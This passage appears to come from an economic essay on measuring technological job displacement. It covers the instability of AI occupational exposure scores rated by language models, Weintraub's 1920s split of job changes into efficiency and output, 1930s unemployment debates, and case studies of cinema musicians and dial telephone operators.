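Many researchers now ask a language model to rate the tasks, which is far cheaper than asking experts. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the 2023 instructions and identical tasks. The average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and some pairs of models agreed on as few as 57 per cent of ratings. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14 to 51 per cent, depending on which of four models rated them. In Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, for example, Claude 4.5 rated accountants highly exposed, but Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

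A newer model can do more than GPT-4, so it may be right to rate more tasks as exposed. But that cannot explain why models from the same period disagree so much about accountants. The choice of model also affects conclusions about jobs. When Yin and colleagues compared counties using one model's ratings, they estimated that AI had significantly reduced local employment. With another model's ratings, they estimated a small positive effect that could have been due to chance.

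Clearer instructions seem to help rating models agree. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses three models to rate whether AI could learn a task by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The models gave the same pass-or-fail answer for about 94 to 95 per cent of nearly 18,000 tasks. The ratings could still be wrong, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Mouchel (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, therefore proposes that raters rely on evidence of what AI systems do in practice and revise the scores periodically.

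Scores built by different methods agree even less. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compared five of them and found that they picked out substantially different kinds of occupation. A 2025 study by Morgan Frank and colleagues, discussed by Lund and colleagues, examined a decade of scores and found only weak correlations between them. Some pairs were negatively correlated, so jobs that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other. The scores differ partly because they cover different technologies, and a robot and a chatbot threaten different jobs. But articles often call all of them "AI exposure", so readers may not realise that a finding about one need not apply to another.

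### How well the scores predict job changes

Massenkoff and McCrory recall a discouraging precedent, a well-known attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. Ten years later, most of that work had not moved abroad, though it could have, and most of those jobs had seen healthy employment growth.

One modest test supports Anthropic's own score. For every ten percentage points of observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of an occupation's growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. The 2023 ratings alone show no such relation. But this test only compares one forecast with another, and Anthropic notes that the government's past forecasts were little better than extending existing trends. When Yin and Ogut adjusted the score to match national employment, the relation shrank by 45 per cent.

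Comparisons with actual employment give mixed results. Jacob Dominski and Yong Suk Lee scored occupations against five stages of AI capability, from narrow machine learning to AI agents. Lund and colleagues report that, between the winter of 2022–23 and the winter of 2024–25, a ten-point increase in exposure was associated with a fall of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points in employment. Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. The two results could both be true, since people who lose a job may find another or stop looking, but such a large fall in employment would be surprising if unemployment had barely changed.

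Over a longer period, exposed occupations have often grown. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) ranked 86 occupations by exposure and followed their share of employment from 2017 to 2023–24. Occupations that ranked higher in 2017 tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.55, and this held for all nine AI models used as raters. Much of this period came before modern chatbots, so the growth shows that exposed occupations were already on a different employment trend, not that AI created the jobs. Similarly, in the tyre factories of the 1920s, the labour needed per tyre fell quickly, but rising sales kept employment growing. An exposure score gives some information about the labour requirement but none about demand.

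Frank and colleagues combined several established scores, giving more weight to the most informative ones. The combination accounted for 29.8 per cent of the differences in unemployment risk between occupations, whereas no single score did well. This helps in deciding which occupations to watch, but weights chosen because they fit past unemployment may fit future unemployment less well, especially if AI acquires new abilities.

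It may also matter which tasks AI takes over. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 study of job advertisements in 39 countries by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey. Advertisements in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.1 per cent overall, but only automation that lowered the expertise a job required predicted job losses and stagnant wages. If AI takes over a translator's routine letters, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people can do it. If it takes over the difficult passages, many more people could do what is left and the translator becomes easier to replace, though the exposure score could be the same in both cases.

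The same score can mean different things for different people within one occupation. Dominski and Lee's *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) points out that younger workers tend to do a narrower range of tasks, while experienced ones also do work that needs human judgement or that rules reserve for people. A junior analyst who spends all day preparing spreadsheets may be far more exposed than the average for the occupation. Anthropic found some sign of this in hiring. After ChatGPT's release, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations averaged 14 per cent below its 2022 level. The fall was only just statistically significant, and older workers saw no such fall.

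## Separating efficiency from lost output in national totals

Exposure scores leave out demand, so they can't show whether higher sales will make up for the work that a machine saves. In December 1932 the economist David Weintraub published *The Displacement of Workers Through Increases in Efficiency and Their Absorption by Industry*, an article with national estimates of both effects for factories, the larger railways and coal mines. He split each year's change in employment into a part due to changes in output per worker, which he called efficiency, and a part due to changes in the amount produced. His estimates came closer than any others of the period to separating jobs lost to new techniques from jobs lost to poor business conditions.

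### Weintraub's accounts for the 1920s

Suppose an industry employs 100 people to make 1,000 units. The next year it makes 1,100 units with 99 people. With the old technique, the extra 100 units would have needed ten more workers. But each unit now takes 0.09 of a worker instead of 0.1, which saves 11 workers on 1,100 units. The industry has gained ten jobs from output and lost 11 to efficiency. If P is output and L is the labour requirement, the change in employment is

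(P₁ − P₀)L₀ − P₁(L₀ − L₁) = 10 − 11 = −1.

The second term is the constructive displacement that Jerome calculated for tyres and lamps. Weintraub set it beside the jobs gained or lost through changes in output each year, and added up the results. The Marxist writer Lewis Corey reprinted Weintraub's yearly figures in *The Decline of American Capitalism*. The table gives them in thousands of jobs for the three groups combined, and corrects two misprints, which are evident because Corey's columns do not add up.

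| Year | Due to efficiency | Due to output | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | −176 | −2,704 | −2,880 |
| 1922 | −998 | +1,797 | +799 |
| 1923 | −250 | +1,860 | +1,610 |
| 1924 | −315 | −781 | −1,096 |
| 1925 | −584 | +1,009 | +425 |
| 1926 | −127 | +406 | +279 |
| 1927 | −70 | −337 | −407 |
| 1928 | −598 | +410 | −188 |
| 1929 | −154 | +609 | +455 |
| Total | −3,272 | +2,269 | −1,003 |

Efficiency removed 3,272,000 jobs over the nine years and output added 2,269,000, so the three groups ended with 1,003,000 fewer jobs than in 1920. The factories account for all of the gain from output.

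| Group | Due to efficiency | Due to output | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | −2,832 | +2,416 | −416 |
| Railways | −345 | −71 | −416 |
| Coal mines | −95 | −76 | −171 |

Jerome also gave Weintraub's factory result as a proportion. For every 100 men that factories needed in 1920, greater efficiency had eliminated 32 jobs by 1929, and higher output had added back 27.

These totals, like those for tyres, depend on the year-to-year method. Jerome's proportions imply that factories employed about nine million workers in 1920. If Weintraub applied each year's saving to that year's output, as Jerome preferred, his figures imply that factory output rose by about 35 per cent over the period. Comparing 1920 directly with 1929 would then give about 3.5 million jobs removed by efficiency using 1929 output, or 2.6 million using 1920 output. The net loss would still be 416,000, because it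 is the change in the number of people at work.

### The slump of 1921 and the recovery of 1922

The share of job losses attributed to efficiency can depend heavily on the period measured. Factories cut 2,208,000 jobs in 1921, and Weintraub attributed 93 per cent of the loss to lower output and 7 per cent to efficiency. Output recovered most of its loss in 1922, but employment didn't. Factories still had 1,384,000 fewer workers than in 1920, and in the combined figures for the two years, efficiency accounts for 79 per cent of that loss.

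This is partly because some firms reorganised during the slump. According to Corey, Ford improved its equipment during a temporary shutdown and in 1922 produced more with 40,000 workers than it had with 57,000. At Ford the layoffs came before the change in technique, whereas at Clague's growing firms the job losses came after it.

But output per worker also moves with the business cycle, even when production methods stay the same. A shoe factory might employ 100 people to make 1,000 pairs a week. If orders fall to 800, the owner could manage with 80 people but might keep 90, because he expects trade to recover and doesn't want to train new staff. When orders return to 1,000, he needs to rehire only ten.

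| Change in orders | Due to efficiency | Due to output | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 800 | +10 | −20 | −10 |
| 800 to 1,000 | −12.5 | +22.5 | +10 |
| Both years | −2.5 | +2.5 | 0 |

By the end of the recovery year, the factory has the same machines, orders and workforce as at the start, yet the method shows a loss of 12.5 jobs to efficiency for that year. Over both years it shows a net loss of 2.5 jobs, because the formula applies the fall in efficiency to 800 pairs but the later rise in efficiency to 1,000.

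Weintraub's figures show the same pattern. In the three years when falling output reduced employment (1921, 1924 and 1927), efficiency removed 561,000 jobs. In the years that followed them (1922, 1925 and 1928), it removed 2,180,000, two-thirds of the total for the whole period. Industry is unlikely to have made two-thirds of its technical progress in just the three years that followed downturns. In *Procyclical Labor Productivity and Competing Theories of the Business Cycle* (1991), Ben Bernanke and Martin Parkinson examined this tendency of output per worker to rise and fall with production in American factories between the wars.

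The total for 1920 to 1929 is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one year, since it spans several slumps and recoveries. This was little help in explaining the Depression while it was going on. The number of factory wage earners fell by almost 40 per cent between 1929 and 1932, the only decline since 1899 to last more than a year. If the pattern of 1921 held, the method would have attributed most of those losses to lower output. But the recovery in 1922 had shown that a rise in output need not bring back as many jobs.

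The recovery that began in 1933 was again slow to create jobs. In *Technology and Livelihood*, Fledderus and van Kleeck (1944) wrote that employment rose until 1937 but lagged behind production, so many industries needed fewer workers for the same output. They recalled that people heard the phrase "technological unemployment" more and more often at the time. Some of this lag would have occurred without any new machines.

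### How long absorption took

Weintraub estimated that, without a recession, absorption in factories took about a year and a half, and his totals allow a rough check. Efficiency removed an average of about 315,000 factory jobs a year. If factories took 18 months to replace each lost job, they would always have been about 472,000 jobs short. In 1929, factory employment was 416,000 below its 1920 level, which is reasonably close.

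The condition about recessions matters a great deal, however. Falling output reduced employment in three of the nine years, when absorption stopped or reversed. A worker displaced early in 1921 could not expect to wait only 18 months, and the estimate was even less useful in the 1930s.

### What the efficiency figures include

Like other figures for constructive displacement, Weintraub's efficiency figures cover more than new machines. They even include some jobs lost only because sales fell. Suppose an industry has two plants with 100 workers each, a modern one that makes 1,000 units and an old one that makes 500. Sales fall by 500 units, and the old plant closes. Nobody has installed a machine, and all 100 workers have lost their jobs because sales fell. But the industry now uses less labour per unit, since only the better plant is left, so the method attributes 67 of the lost jobs to output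 and 33 to efficiency.

Jobs can also move between industries without disappearing. In his Works Progress Administration paper, Kaplan compared a car manufacturer that bought its carburettors with one that made its own. If the second firm starts to buy them too, it will need fewer workers for each car, but somebody still has to make the carburettors. Kaplan therefore wanted investigators to measure all the labour in a product, from the raw material onwards. Weintraub's total for factories would not change if another factory made the carburettors, but it would show a gain in efficiency if a factory dismissed its lorry drivers and hired a haulage firm.

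Shorter hours, by contrast, make efficiency gains look smaller when measured per worker. Between 1899 and 1939, a group of industries with good records cut the workers needed per unit of output by about 58 per cent, but the man-hours by about 65 per cent. Jerome thought the change in hours during the 1920s was too small to matter much. In the 1930s, employers cut the working week by about a fifth from its 1929 length, a larger reduction than in the previous 30 years.

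Suppose 100 people in a factory each work 48 hours a week. New machinery raises output per hour by 25 per cent, and the owner cuts the week to 38.4 hours, so the same 100 people make the same quantity as before. A split based on the number of workers shows no gain in efficiency, while one based on hours shows that the factory needs 960 fewer hours of work a week, equivalent to 20 of the old jobs. The shorter week has spread the loss of work across everyone instead of laying off 20 people. Weintraub's method would have to use hours to give a fair account of the 1930s.

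The output figures also include some effects of technology. Corey argued that railways and coal mines had lost business for technical reasons. Lorries took freight from the railways, hydroelectric plants burned no coal, and steam plants burned less coal for the same power. On his reading, the 147,000 jobs that Weintraub attributed to falling output in those two groups should also be counted as lost to technology. Some of the jobs gained from rising output depend on efficiency too, since better methods can raise sales.

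The split therefore shows exactly how output and output per worker changed. It doesn't explain why each changed, so it doesn't separate technological from cyclical unemployment.

### Jobs in the rest of the economy

The three groups had lost a million jobs by 1929, but unemployment did not necessarily rise by a million, because displaced workers could move into shops, garages or offices. Corey calculated that the number of people with an occupation rose by 7,180,000 between 1919 and 1929. Over the same years, factories, railways, mines and farms shed 1,155,000 workers, including clerical staff. Other trades therefore had to absorb 8,335,000 people, of whom about six in seven were additions to the labour force.

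Corey thought that distribution, motor transport, garages, cinemas and similar businesses probably took on more than three million people, and he estimated that construction added 320,000. But the statistics were poor, and he could only guess how many people were still without work. The economist Wesley Mitchell had estimated early in 1929 that unemployment rose by more than 650,000 between 1920 and 1927. Mitchell offered this as a minimum because he had left out farm workers and had weak figures for trades with nearly half of all employees. Corey thought the increase was more likely to be at least a million, which would have put normal unemployment in the 1920s at about 2.5 million.

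Corey saw the fall in factory, railway, mining and farm jobs as a sign that capitalism had begun to decline, because the same industries had absorbed millions of workers in earlier decades. Jerome gave more weight to the growth of services and did not draw that conclusion. The figures for services were too weak to show who was right, but Jerome's caution seems better founded, because Corey treated the industries with the best statistics as if they represented the whole economy.

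### How much output would full recovery need?

By 1937 Weintraub had turned to how far production would have to rise to bring unemployment back to its 1929 level. He and Harold Posner studied this for the National Resources Committee, a federal planning body that was reporting on technological trends. In *Unemployment and increasing productivity*, Weintraub and Posner (1937) estimated that output of goods and services in 1937 would have to be about 20 per cent higher than in 1929, assuming that output per worker, working hours and the mix of goods and services were the same as in 1935.

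This may seem odd, since the country had managed with much less unemployment in 1929 while producing less. But more people now wanted jobs, and each worker produced more. To leave the same share of the labour force unemployed, output has to grow in step with the labour force multiplied by output per worker. Time reported in 1939 that about 500,000 new workers entered the labour market each year. Eight years at that rate would have added four million people to a labour force of nearly 49 million, or about 8 per cent. Output per worker would then have had to be about 11 per cent higher than in 1929 to produce the total of 20 per cent:

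1.08 × 1.11 ≈ 1.20

On these rough figures, efficiency accounts for a little over half of the extra output required, and population growth accounts for the rest. Even if efficiency had not improved after 1929, the country would have needed to exceed its 1929 output to bring unemployment back down.

The assumption about hours matters just as much. If everyone had returned to the 1929 working week, which was about a quarter longer, and had produced as much per hour as in 1935, output would have had to reach 50 per cent above its 1929 level. Spending $1,000 on haircuts supports more work than spending it on light bulbs, so a shift towards services would have lowered the output target. Further gains in output per worker would have raised it.

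Weintraub and Posner had turned an account of past job losses into a test of whether the economy would produce enough. This was an advance because no one had to decide which unemployed people had lost their jobs to machines. The test did not show whether a shortfall in output would come from employers adopting machines too fast or from customers spending too little.

Opponents of a still shorter working week used similar arithmetic to argue that the country might soon run short of labour. They said that making up the backlog of durable goods would take another eight or nine million workers at the hours people then worked. Both sides agreed that enough production would put almost everybody to work, but they disagreed about whether production would soon reach that level.

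### Machines, demand or investment

The recovery of the 1930s gave strong evidence that employment depended on output. Fortune's *How Can the U.S. Achieve Full Employment?* (1939) reported that private jobs outside farming rose from 27.7 million in 1932 to 34.6 million in 1937. This growth came despite all the new machinery. More than two million jobs disappeared in 1938, when business turned down, and mechanisation could not plausibly have eliminated that many in a single year.

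The next recovery seemed to offer stronger evidence that machines were displacing workers. In October 1939 the Federal Reserve's index of production stood at 120, just above its 1937 peak of 118, but employment was more than a million lower than at that peak. Time attributed this mainly to better technique, citing a machine that let one man bend 120 car-window strips an hour, where a team of five had bent 50. It also acknowledged that the production index gave heavy weight to certain industries. The comparison has a more basic flaw, since the index measured industrial production while the employment figures included shops, offices and other services. If shops dismissed staff because they had fewer customers, factories would appear to have become more efficient.

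Time reported that production in October 1939 was only about 5 per cent below its 1929 peak, while about nine million people were unemployed. The number of jobs outside farming had fallen by only 1,492,000 since 1929, but the labour force had grown by about five million, at 500,000 newcomers a year. Most of the extra unemployment therefore came from jobs the economy had not added, so layoff records could not account for it.

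Gill and Weintraub testified on 26 April 1940, the last day of the Temporary National Economic Committee's hearings on technology. The National Research Project published a 21-page report based on their testimony, Gill's *Unemployment and technological change* (1940). The committee had many explanations of unemployment to consider. Its list of subjects for the hearings included "lack of investment as cause of unemployment", whether industry needed more capacity, and whether unemployment was "secular or technological", where "secular" means long-lasting.

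Corey quotes the president of the National Industrial Conference Board, who answered the charge that machines destroyed jobs by going further than Douglas. He held that the extra demand would employ new workers as well as the displaced ones. The 1940 hearings also covered research at General Motors, low-priced cars, and the direct and indirect employment that International Business Machines provided. Measuring a new office machine's effect on jobs in this last way would mean counting the people who built, sold and serviced it and the clerks who used it, then subtracting the clerks it replaced.

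Corey objected that making a machine must take less labour than the machine saves, or the buyer would gain nothing. This is roughly right, but only for a fixed amount of output. He also objected that prices had not fallen as productivity rose between 1923 and 1929. This wasn't true of every industry, since tyres and light bulbs became cheaper in the 1920s. Where firms kept their prices up, the savings went into profits, and the number of new jobs depended on whether the owners spent or invested the money.

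Many economists of the late 1930s looked for the cause here. In 1938 *An Economic Program for American Democracy*, by seven economists from Harvard and Tufts, argued that a long expansion had ended with the collapse of 1929 and that stagnation had followed. Hansen, who had stressed rigid wages at the start of the decade, now held that private investment was too small to use the country's savings because the population was growing more slowly, there was no new territory to settle, and no new industry had replaced railways or cars as an outlet for capital. The committee had held eight days of hearings on savings and investment in May 1939.

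On this view, part of the trouble with technology was that too few inventions led to new roads, factories and power lines, which take a great deal of work to build before the invention saves any. A cheap alteration that lets a mill dismiss workers creates little work beforehand. Kaplan had allowed for this difference in the Project's plans by proposing to compare the labour that each kind of equipment saved with the labour needed to build it. He also noted that capital goods industries had fallen unusually far in the Depression and had been slow to recover.

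Jerome had already seen how machines might make booms and slumps worse. Between 1922 and 1929, machinery production was far less stable than production of everyday goods such as food, scoring 6.6 against 1.4 on F. C. Mills's index of instability. As industry relied more on machines, more people worked in the trades that suffered most in a slump. But Jerome also noted that owners of expensive machinery lose money whenever it stands idle, which gives them a reason to keep production regular.

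A business leader, an investment economist and Weintraub could all have accepted the figures in his table. They disagreed about what would have happened to output if production methods had changed more slowly or people had spent more, which the table can't show because it records only what did happen.

### The war and later research

War orders then supplied the demand. Fledderus and van Kleeck, who had begun their study during the years of high unemployment, finished it amid shortages of labour and materials. Young men who had despaired of finding work went into the armed forces, and war industries hired more people, whose wages increased the demand for civilian goods. A new kind of idleness, "priorities unemployment", appeared in towns where civilian factories could not get materials because munitions came first.

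The unemployed found work quickly during the war, which is strong evidence against the claim that modern industry could no longer use the people it had displaced. It is weaker evidence that private business would have employed them in peacetime, because the government was buying the extra output and the armed forces had taken millions of men off the labour market. Fledderus and van Kleeck reported that people feared unemployment would return when government orders stopped. Full employment ended the debate before anyone had established what share of 1930s unemployment was technological, how many displaced factory workers had found service jobs, or whether private investment would have revived by itself.

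Later research made it clearer how much technique had improved. Fabricant (1942), in *Productivity of Labor in Peace and War*, described a long and steady peacetime rise in output per man-hour. In the early 2000s the economic historian Alexander Field went further, proposing that the years from 1929 to 1941 were the most technologically progressive of any comparable period in American economic history (extract posted by Zaccone, 2024, in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*). Field argued that businesses and government contractors had put a wide range of new techniques to use. Counts of new technical books, which tend to appear when an innovation reaches the market, also suggest that the 1930s were technologically progressive.

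Field measured multifactor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and compared one peak of the business cycle with the next. Comparing peaks removes much of the distortion in Weintraub's yearly figures, because firms have few idle workers at a peak. Some remains because defence production was already rising by 1941.

If Field is right, industry was quickly learning to produce more with less labour, and President Roosevelt and the many members of his administration who thought technology had added to unemployment were responding to a real change. But this doesn't mean that machines caused the Depression. Better techniques raised the amount the economy could produce, while spending remained too low to buy it. Faster progress meant that output had to rise further before everyone had work, as Weintraub and Posner had calculated. With enough spending, the same progress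 would have made the country richer, and during the war it helped to supply both the military and civilians.

### Applying the split today

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now compares output with hours worked every quarter and covers services as well as factories, so anyone can repeat Weintraub's calculation for most of the economy. The monthly employment figures alone can't separate efficiency from lost output, because they give only the net change in jobs. In November 2026, the number of jobs fell by 6,000. Rapid technical change could have raised efficiency enough to remove 300,000 jobs while higher output added 294,000, or efficiency could have stayed the same while weak demand reduced output very slightly.

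Even with good figures for output and hours, separating the effects of efficiency and output doesn't show how many jobs AI removed. Take an invented economy with 100 million workers, where output rises by 3 per cent in a year, output per hour rises by 2.5 per cent, and the working week stays the same. Higher output adds three million jobs and efficiency removes about 2.5 million, so employment grows by about half a million. The 2.5 million can't all be attributed to AI, because output per hour rises in most years anyway. If it had been growing by 1.5 per cent a year before AI arrived, then at that rate efficiency would have removed about 1.5 million jobs without AI.

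That leaves a million jobs to explain. AI might account for all of them, but so might the closure of weak restaurants and shops, or a recovery in which firms get more work from staff they kept through a slow period. AI might also have raised output by making some services cheaper, in which case it created some of the three million jobs too. Even if efficiency had grown at its old rate, AI could still have displaced people while progress elsewhere slowed.

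Measuring the output of services is still difficult, and much of the work that AI can do is in offices. For example, a translation agency with 100 employees might use AI to halve its prices. If customers then order 60 per cent more translation and the agency cuts its staff to 80, its revenue falls by 20 per cent. A statistician who records the lower prices will find that higher output added 60 jobs and greater efficiency removed 80. One who misses the price cut will see output and staff both down by a fifth and no change in efficiency, and will correctly count a net loss of 20 jobs but wrongly attribute it to weak demand instead of greater efficiency.

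The split can also make job gains from AI hard to recognise, because many of them occur in other industries. Suppose software lets insurers cut 1,000 claims clerks, and a technology company hires 1,000 people for two years to build a data centre. The loss of the clerks' jobs is recorded as a gain in efficiency in insurance, and the builders' jobs as a rise in output in construction. Total employment stays the same, and the accounts don't link the two changes. The builders would have been hired even if the software had replaced nobody, as long as investors expected it to replace workers.

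Once the data centre is built, it might need only 100 people to run it, and unless the company starts another, employment will be 900 lower than before. A total taken during a construction boom can therefore make AI look harmless to jobs, just as 1921 made efficiency look unimportant. The total also doesn't show what happened to the clerks, few of whom will have become electricians.

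## Studies of single plants and industries

National totals can show that output per worker rose, but linking the rise to a particular machine requires more detailed evidence. In the 1920s and 1930s, investigators visited factories, asked managers what had changed, and compared the labour each job took before and after the change.

### Counting crews

The comparison needs the crew size and output under both the old method and the new one. Suppose ten men in a brickyard used to move 100 tons of clay a day with barrows, and six men now move 120 tons with a conveyor. The crew has shrunk by four, but moving 120 tons with barrows would have taken 12 men, so the constructive displacement is six.

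Jerome's staff collected such numbers through 710 inspections and 320 replies by post. The establishments reported 757 labour-saving changes since 1920, more than a third of which were better ways of moving materials. Jerome tabulated the results of 356 changes, which saved the labour of 5,572 men, or 8,633 after he allowed for higher output.

Nearly two-thirds of these changes saved fewer than ten men each, so Jerome inferred that a substantial part of an industry's saving comes from "nibbling away at the size of the staff". But these small changes account for less of the total than his remark suggests. He also added up the changes at each plant, before allowing for higher output.

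| Men saved at the plant | Plants | Men saved | Share of all men saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 132 | 498 | 9 |
| 10 to 19 | 50 | 686 | 12 |
| 20 to 49 | 40 | 1,135 | 20 |
| 50 to 99 | 15 | 916 | 16 |
| 100 or more | 9 | 2,339 | 42 |

Nine of the 246 plants account for 42 per cent of the men saved. If the staff had happened to miss three or four of those plants, the total would have been much lower, although the typical change would have looked the same.

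The larger total, 8,633, is even less reliable. Of the 356 changes, 287 came mostly from visits in the summer of 1925, when the staff asked about every labour-saving change. For these, the allowance for higher output raises the saving only from 4,115 men to 4,371. The other 69 came from a postal inquiry in 1928, which asked each firm for the one change since 1920 that had saved the most labour. For these, the allowance nearly triples the saving, from 1,457 men to 4,262. Eight of the postal replies account for 3,139 men, more than a third of the grand total.

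The inspections are therefore a better guide to ordinary factories. The savings at those plants equalled 4.6 per cent of the workforce, or about 1 per cent a year. Jerome warned against stressing this percentage, because some plants had not reported all their changes. Plants also differed widely from the average. His staff inspected 87 iron and steel foundries, and only 34 reported any labour-saving change. Four foundries that made car parts employed 38 per cent of the workers but reported nearly half of the changes.

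### What a crew leaves out

Jerome counted only the men at the operation itself. If the brickyard's conveyor needs a mechanic for half of each day, it saves five and a half men, not six. In the memorandum published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Clague explained that direct labour is easy to measure and that an investigator can make a rough allowance for cleaning, repairs and supervision. Engineering research and toolmaking are much harder to apportion. The problem gets worse in narrower studies, because there is no natural way to assign one machine a share of a toolroom that serves the whole factory.

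Even the direct labour saving from a machine could vary widely. In the Bureau's study of glass, the semi-automatic bottle machine needed 29 to 71 per cent less labour than the best hand process, depending on the kind of bottle, and the fully automatic machine needed 86 to 97 per cent less. An investigator who studied only one kind of bottle could have badly misjudged the saving in the rest of the industry.

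A crew's output can rise greatly while its size barely changes. Meredith Givens, who inspected steelworks for Jerome's study, estimated that an average blast furnace needed 116 men in 1884 and about 120 in 1929. Over roughly the same period, a furnace's daily output rose from 54 tons to 584. The labour needed per ton of iron fell by about nine-tenths, but crew counts alone would not show this because the average crew grew by about four men.

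The National Research Project tried to deal with these problems by recording far more at each plant in its survey of over 700 factories. Kaplan's paper for the Works Progress Administration explains that comparing two machines' performance was not enough, because a new machine nearly always comes with a rearrangement of the work around it. The Project therefore measured labour for the whole process. For the industries it took over from the National Bureau, it planned to record output, employment and payrolls by department, with direct and indirect labour shown separately. It also asked for prices, the cost of materials and fuel, the capital invested, and the workers needed on both old and new equipment.

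For some products, the staff then studied the labour used before materials reached the factory. Brick and cement plants usually dug their own raw materials, so the survey could cover that work as a separate department. Sawmills bought logs, so the staff surveyed logging camps. For flour and beet sugar, they planned to use the Project's own estimates of the labour needed to grow wheat and beets. They also asked machine builders how much labour went into particular machines.

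All this made the measurement of labour much more complete, but there was still no comparison group. When a plant had bought a machine and also lost half its orders, it was as difficult as before to separate the effects of the two on employment.

### Musicians and the sound film

The Bureau of Labor Statistics studied cinema musicians, whose jobs higher ticket sales could do little to save. Many cinemas had employed an orchestra or a pianist to accompany silent films. Sound films came with recorded music, so a cinema could sell twice as many tickets without employing any musicians. Drawing partly on the Bureau's work, Jerome reported that sound film cut the employment of musicians in cinemas by about half.

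The link between sound film and the lost work is unusually clear, because the new equipment did exactly what the musicians had done. But sound film spread only shortly before the Depression. Cinemas that closed for lack of customers also dismissed their musicians, and some others would probably have cut their orchestras to save money even if films had stayed silent. Comparing cinemas that installed sound early with similar ones that waited would have helped separate these causes. The figure of one half also leaves out people who found work recording film music, possibly in another city.

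### Telephone operators and the dial

Growth in telephone use almost completely hid the effect of dial telephones on operators' jobs. Operators had connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, whereas dialing worked switches at the exchange directly. The Bell companies still had more operators in 1930 (143,979) than in 1921 (118,470), but the Bureau calculated that they would have needed 69,421 more at the old rate.

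These figures imply that business grew by 80 per cent and business per operator by 48 per cent. The Bureau's calculation cannot show how much of the increase per operator came from the dial, since fewer than a third of Bell telephones had dial service by 1930. It also assumes that the 1921 rate would have continued. But connecting calls by hand became harder as a city's network grew, because each new subscriber could call all the others and more calls had to pass through several operators. Without the dial, the companies might have needed more than 69,421 extra operators, or the cost might have kept some customers from getting a telephone.

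In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) returned to the case with a comparison that the Bureau had not made. AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies, converted its network to dial service one exchange at a time. Most towns of up to 100,000 people switched all at once, in a few minutes. The timing was partly arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

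The two economists established the dates from a company document and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They then used census records from 1910 to 1940 for about 2,850 smaller cities, 261 of which had converted by 1940. The method compares changes, not levels:

effect of the dial = change in converted cities − change in other cities over the same years.

Suppose the number of young operators falls from 100 to 40 in each converted city and rises from 100 to 110 in each of the other cities. The estimated effect is −60 − 10 = −70 operators per converted city. Subtracting the change in the other cities removes the effect of the Depression and anything else that happened to both groups, provided that it affected them equally.

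Conversion cut the number of young women working as operators by 50 to 80 per cent, and the fall came immediately. It removed almost 2 per cent of all the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in those cities. (AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.)

The census counted 182,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, a drop of only 16 per cent. But the number who were young, white, American-born women fell from about 108,000 to 42,000. Long-distance calls and enquiries still needed operators, and the companies kept older, more experienced women for that work.

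Many of the lost jobs were future openings. As many as 40 per cent of operators left each year, so an exchange with 100 operators might hire 40 women annually. If conversion eliminated 80 of the posts, it also eliminated 32 of those yearly openings. Layoff records could not include the women who would have filled them.

### Operators who lost their jobs and girls who never had them

Feigenbaum and Gross traced the women already at the switchboards from one census to the next to find out what happened to them. Many had married and changed their names, so the usual methods of matching records did not work for them. The researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had built online, and traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They compared each operator, where they could, with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood.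 They then checked whether the gap between operators and neighbours differed in cities that had converted.

Ten years later, operators in converted cities were about eight percentage points less likely to still be operators than those elsewhere. This gap is much smaller than the fall in jobs because most young operators would have left within ten years anyway. Women who had been over 25 at the start fared worst. They were 12 to 14 points less likely to be operators and about seven points less likely to be working at all. Few of the displaced women found other jobs with telephone companies or at private switchboards. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

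Girls who reached working age after the conversion did better. The share of young women in work did not fall in converted cities. More of them became typists and secretaries, and more took lower-paid jobs such as waitressing. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for the labor of young women who could no longer become operators. They saw no sign that wages had fallen much, though their wage data were limited.

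In 1930s terms, the cities had absorbed the same number of workers, though not the same individuals. But this recovery was weaker where the Depression had weakened demand, and in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing. In these places, the loss of operators' jobs seems to have outweighed the growth of new jobs.

The main objection is that AT&T did not choose cities at random. Large cities converted first, and the converted cities were also richer and more often had unionised operators. In a separate study of AT&T's decisions, Feigenbaum and Gross found that automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. If large cities were also creating office jobs faster, the growth in secretaries might have happened without automatic switching. The researchers therefore allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes, and found that employment had been moving in parallel before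 the conversions. They also got similar results after allowing for expected local job growth. These checks make the objection much less serious, but they cannot rule out an unrecorded difference between cities.

The tracing reached only about 17 per cent of the 1920 operators in the cities studied, and women with descendants interested in family history may have led different lives from the rest. The researchers gave more weight to the kinds of women the family trees tended to miss. This corrects for differences in age or marital status, but not for traits the census didn't record.

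A more basic limit is the size of the change. Two per cent of a city's employed young women can probably find other work more easily than 20 per cent could, so the result may not hold for a technology that replaces many occupations at once.

### Cheap electricity and concrete

In *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption*, Miguel Morin, an economist at Cambridge, studied whether concrete plants where electricity became cheaper during the Depression produced more or employed fewer people. The machine was usually an electric mixer, which replaced men using shovels.

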